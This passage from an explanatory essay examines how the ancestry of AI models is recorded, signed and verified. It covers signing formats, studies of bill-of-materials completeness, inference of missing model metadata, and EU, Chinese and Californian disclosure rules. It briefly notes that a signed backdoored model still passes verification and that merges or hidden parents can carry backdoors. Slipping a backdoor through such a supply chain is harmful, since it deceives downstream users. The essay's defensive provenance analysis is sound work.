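| Supplier | the laboratory | the medical software firm | the hobbyist |
| Hash | a41f | 7c90 | e25b |
| CycloneDX `ancestors` | none | Alder (a41f) | Alder-Clinic (7c90), Alder-Chat (3d08) |
| SPDX `descendantOf` | none | Alder | Alder-Clinic, Alder-Chat |
| SPDX `trainedOn` | web text | doctors' letters | none |
| Note on method | trained from scratch | fine-tuned | equal merge |

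The merge's record names only its two parents. An investigator finds Alder by looking up Alder-Clinic's record, and the hash confirms that that record describes the same files, not a later version with the same name. To trace forward from Alder, the investigator has to search for every record that lists a41f as an ancestor, which works only if somebody has collected the records in one place.

SPDX can also describe distillation, which the Hub's form can't. Suppose the firm had another model, Birch, write some of the doctors' letters. The firm could record that Birch `generates` the dataset and that Alder-Clinic is `trainedOn` it. Anyone following those two links from Alder-Clinic would reach Birch, the teacher. Birch's system prompt, which can also pass on a trait, would probably have to go in a free-text note.

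### How a signature works

The hobbyist can type anything into the ancestry fields. A cryptographic signature makes the record harder to alter and shows who issued it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

To sign Alder, the laboratory runs a program that calculates a hash for every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokeniser. The program puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest, and signs it with a private key that only the laboratory has. It saves the signature in a separate file, so the model does not change.

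Somebody who downloads Alder uses the laboratory's public key to check the signature on the manifest. The verification program then recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with those in the manifest. If anyone has changed even one weight since the laboratory signed the manifest, a hash will differ and the check will fail. The downloader also needs to know that the key belongs to the laboratory. A certificate can establish this, or the laboratory can use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online account.

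A signature made for one set of files fails verification on any other, but a paper certificate of analysis, like the one for the Coldrif solvent, isn't tied to the goods in this way.

### A valid signature on a false statement

The check would still pass if the laboratory had signed a backdoored version of Alder. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains why by separating the kinds of claim a developer can sign. An integrity claim identifies the exact files. A provenance claim states the inputs and process that produced the model, and other claims can cover properties such as a test score. The signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim is true.

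If IplanRio had signed Rio 3.5 together with its launch card, every check would have succeeded even with Nex-N2-Pro missing from the list of parents. In June 2025, the OpenSSF format had only a reserved space for extra information such as ancestry, with support promised for later. A signature in that format therefore covered the model's files, and it covered a statement of ancestry only if the developer had put one in a signed file.

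The Coalition's answer to false claims is that users will stop trusting whoever makes them. Losing that trust hurts a company with a reputation to protect, but it matters little to an anonymous uploader, who can open another account. The penalty also depends on somebody noticing the false claim. Nex-AGI noticed the problem with Rio because the model was its own.

Repeating the work can verify some provenance claims. Anyone with both parents and the exact recipe can redo a merge and see whether the weights match. Redoing a merge or quantising a model again takes little computing power. Repeating a fine-tuning run requires the original data and a lot of computing power, and small differences between machines can produce slightly different weights.

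Another approach is to create the record during training, before anyone can omit a parent model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions several systems that do this. AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials as the model trains, with hashes of the datasets, and AICert uses special hardware to tie the training settings and data to the finished model. These systems would make it much harder to hide a base model, but they would not reveal a teacher model, because a dataset's hash identifies the file and not the source of its text.

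The Coalition recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could change it before publication. Checking a model against an early signature can also catch honest mistakes. If IplanRio had signed the finished version of Rio and checked the upload against that signature, it would have caught the mix-up it later described.

The old signature does not match the files once the weights change, so the volunteer who quantises the merge has to sign the new files. The only link back to the hobbyist's signature is then the volunteer's statement that one model came from the other. The Coalition suggests that developers check a parent model's signed claims and pass them on with their own, which would at least give an investigator a named person to ask at each tier.

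Signing a model removes the risk of tampering by a hub or other distributor only for people who check the signature against the right identity, so the Coalition overstates the protection when it writes that signing "completely" removes this risk. Among the programs that Nguyen and colleagues examined, no recurring way of loading a flagged model included an integrity check.

### Who signs models

Signing a model is easy. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing software, shows that it takes one command to sign a model and another to verify it.

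Adoption is harder to measure. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. OpenSSF reports building signing into NGC and into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. But NVIDIA is a large company signing its own work. A signature would be most informative on the merges and repackaged copies later in the chain, where the uploader is often a volunteer. OpenSSF has pointed out that nothing on open hubs such as Hugging Face indicates that an uploaded model is the one its developers meant to release.

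### A score of 54 for a nearly empty form

Erfan and colleagues measured how much a bill of materials would contain for each widely used model on the Hub. They started with 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used a free program from the security organisation OWASP to generate a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format from each model's page and files. The program also scored each bill's completeness out of 100.

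The average was 54.3, which sounds like a form that is half filled in. The scoring makes it look better than it is. The program awards points in five groups according to the share of fields present, then deducts a percentage if too many important ones are missing. Some of the fields, such as the format's version number, are ones that the program fills in by itself. A bill with the lowest result that the study found in every group would score

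20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1

before the deduction, and 46.6 after losing 5%. This is also the lowest score that any model received. The scale therefore starts at about 47 in practice, and the average model is less than eight points above the bottom. The best score was 68.7.

The individual fields are more informative than the total:

| Field | Share of bills that have it |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
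| Any description | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Almost every bill of materials has a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 have one that is more than placeholder text. A company that only checked whether the field was filled in would pass nearly all of them.

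The zero for intended use is probably due as much to the program as to the uploaders. It is hard to believe that not one of almost 98,000 popular models had a usable sentence about its purpose, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the program extracts information may affect which fields appear. A patient reader may therefore find information that the program missed.

Their list of fields has no entry for the base model, so Rio's launch card would have lost no points for leaving out Nex-N2-Pro, or for leaving out Qwen as well. The 269 models with the top score include many quantised copies of well-known models, so a model can score highly and still be several steps from the original. The program also checks only whether an entry exists, so it can't detect a false one.

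Some developers document their work well. Among models whose pages gave both a research paper and a dataset, 49% listed technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. Models from developers who write papers probably need an investigator least, and documentation gaps are largest among models that nobody has described elsewhere.

### Guessing the missing entries

Software might fill in the form if uploaders won't. Ajibode and colleagues tried this with 317,133 language models from a January 2025 snapshot of the Hub. Their method, SemFin, relies on the configuration file, a short list of settings that the Transformers library needs to load a model.

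Each way of changing a model tends to leave traces in this file. A quantised copy usually gains a setting for the number of bits per weight, and a fine-tune for classifying text often gains one called `problem_type`. Ajibode and colleagues recorded which settings were present, but not their values, along with the tags on the model's page. They trained a separate classifier for each of five entries, using models for which the entry was known. They removed any tag that exactly matched the correct entry, to avoid giving away the answer.

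They tested the classifiers on 16,579 other models and compared them with a simpler method from Horwitz and colleagues, which takes a vote among a model's known relatives. The last column shows the better result from two versions of that vote, counting only models for which it gave an answer.

| Missing entry | SemFin accuracy | Vote among relatives |
|---|---|---|
| How the model was made from its parent | 83.2% | 68.0% |
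| Task | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Licence | 74.2% | 67.6% |
| Architecture | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Software library | 94.5% | 95.0% |

The relatives' votes did slightly better on architecture and library because these seldom change from parent to child. SemFin helped most with how a model was made, which its relatives often don't share. It also gave an answer for every model in the test, whereas the votes gave none for 7.5% to 16.6% of them.

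The 83.2% measures how often SemFin's answers match those that Ajibode and colleagues counted as correct. They assigned these by searching configuration files, tags and names for words such as "4bit" and "merged", which may not always reflect what the developer did.

They then used SemFin to fill in the method for 167,089 models and the licence for 188,976. The number of chains they could follow with a known method at every step rose about fourfold, from 31,795 to 131,788. The number with a known licence at every step slightly more than doubled, from 60,965 to 131,356. The paper's abstract gives these increases as 75.9% and 53.6%, but those figures are the shares of the final totals that SemFin's guesses added.

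Filling in the missing information raised the share of chains consisting only of fine-tuning from 39% to 57% and lowered the share consisting only of merging from 17% to 4%. People who merge models seem to label their work more often than people who fine-tune them, so a count based on declared labels overstates how common merging is.

The share of licence patterns with a conflict rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%. The most common conflict was a model that forbids commercial use followed by a descendant that allows it. These percentages count each distinct sequence of licences once, however many models follow it, so they don't measure the share of models that break a licence. The guessed licences add further uncertainty, because each guess is right 74.2% of the time. If the errors are independent, two guesses in the same chain are both right only 55% of the time.

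A more basic problem is that a guessed licence gives nobody permission to do anything. If an uploader never chose a licence, software can estimate which one similar uploaders chose, but a company can't rely on that estimate in court. It is better to treat the guess as a reason to write to the uploader.

SemFin labels links that a developer or a program has already recorded, so it also doesn't find undeclared parents. When a merge had several parents, Ajibode and colleagues kept only the one with the most downloads, to avoid counting the same model repeatedly. That rule is reasonable for their statistics, but applied to Rio's corrected card, it would have removed one of the two parents again.

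The configuration files in their data often contain a useful clue to ancestry, an entry called `_name_or_path` that records where the developer loaded the starting model from. The file for a model called rockchatbot, for example, gives `microsoft/DialoGPT-small`. Combining this entry with the `base_model` field, Ajibode and colleagues found some text about a starting point for 93% of the models. Much of it was useless, such as the path to a temporary folder on somebody's computer, which left 150,951 usable pairs of parent and child. Because software often writes the entry automatically, it may be present even when the uploader doesn't name a parent. But it may be wrong if the developer copied the file from a related model, and anyone who wants to hide a parent can easily delete it.

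### Laws that ask about the base model

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build products on it. This documentation must include the model's architecture, its licence and the kind and origin of its training data, but the Act doesn't specifically require it to name the parent model. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a documentation form on which a developer who modified or fine-tuned another general-purpose model is supposed to name that model.

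The European Commission's guidelines of the same month explain when a company that changes a model becomes a provider itself. As a rule of thumb, this happens when its own training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original:

modifier's compute > ⅓ × original compute.

If Cursor's account of Composer 2 refers to all the computing power involved, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as training the Kimi base did. That is about nine times the threshold, so Cursor would count as a provider for any sales in the EU. As a modifier, it would have to document only its changes.

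Merging and quantising use almost no computing power and fall far below the threshold. The hobbyist and the volunteer would therefore not become providers, even though records are most likely to go missing at their tiers. The Act also exempts many openly licensed models from the documentation duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". A compute threshold makes sense for deciding who can afford the paperwork, but not for tracing flaws, because a ten-minute merge can bring in a backdoor from a second parent.

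China has a more direct rule. In April 2024 its internet regulator told companies with generative AI applications to display the name and filing number of the registered model they use, either prominently or on the product's information page. A customer of a Chinese FrontDesk would learn which registered model the product uses. The notice doesn't have to list that model's parents, so an investigator can use it to trace back one tier at most.

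California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train a generative AI system, including whether they used synthetic data. That disclosure could alert a buyer to possible distillation, but the developer doesn't have to name the model that generated the data.

### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

The smallest participants are usually the first to struggle with a record-keeping duty. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) reports that small pharmacies lack the resources and systems to exchange data on every package, which is partly why the FDA keeps giving them more time. A hobbyist who merges models has even less reason to fill in a long form, and might stop publishing or move to another site.

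For models, most of this cost is avoidable. The hobbyist's merging program has already read both parents' files, so it could automatically write their names and hashes into the new model. The expensive entries are those that need judgement, such as a safety assessment, and a law could leave these to the company that sells the final product. The FDA's rules for syrups make the manufacturer responsible for testing for similar reasons.

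Companies can also have commercial reasons to keep a base model secret, and Cursor probably did. Competitors who know the base model know where to start, and a list of training data can reveal even more. Drug regulation offers a compromise. The FDA could look up Huahai's customers in its own files, and companies did not necessarily have to tell patients who their suppliers were. A regulator with a confidential register of base models could similarly warn the companies affected by a flaw. But customers would have to wait for the warning, and outsiders like Nex-AGI would not have access to the register.

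The hardest objection to answer is that these records can create false assurance. A neat but unchecked form can be worse than none, as the syrup makers' certificates showed. Erfan and colleagues advise developers not to assume a bill of materials is complete because it exists, and they want the software to distinguish real content from placeholders. That would expose the empty descriptions, but not plausible but false entries.

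Somebody has to compare the record with the model to find out whether the record is true. Checking every model on the Hub would be expensive, but checking a random sample might be enough to make false entries risky for developers. European regulators similarly test a sample of medicines against companies' own nitrosamine assessments. Comparing weights could check the stated base model or the parents of a merge. No equally good check exists for a stated teacher, so that part of the record would still depend largely on the developer's word.
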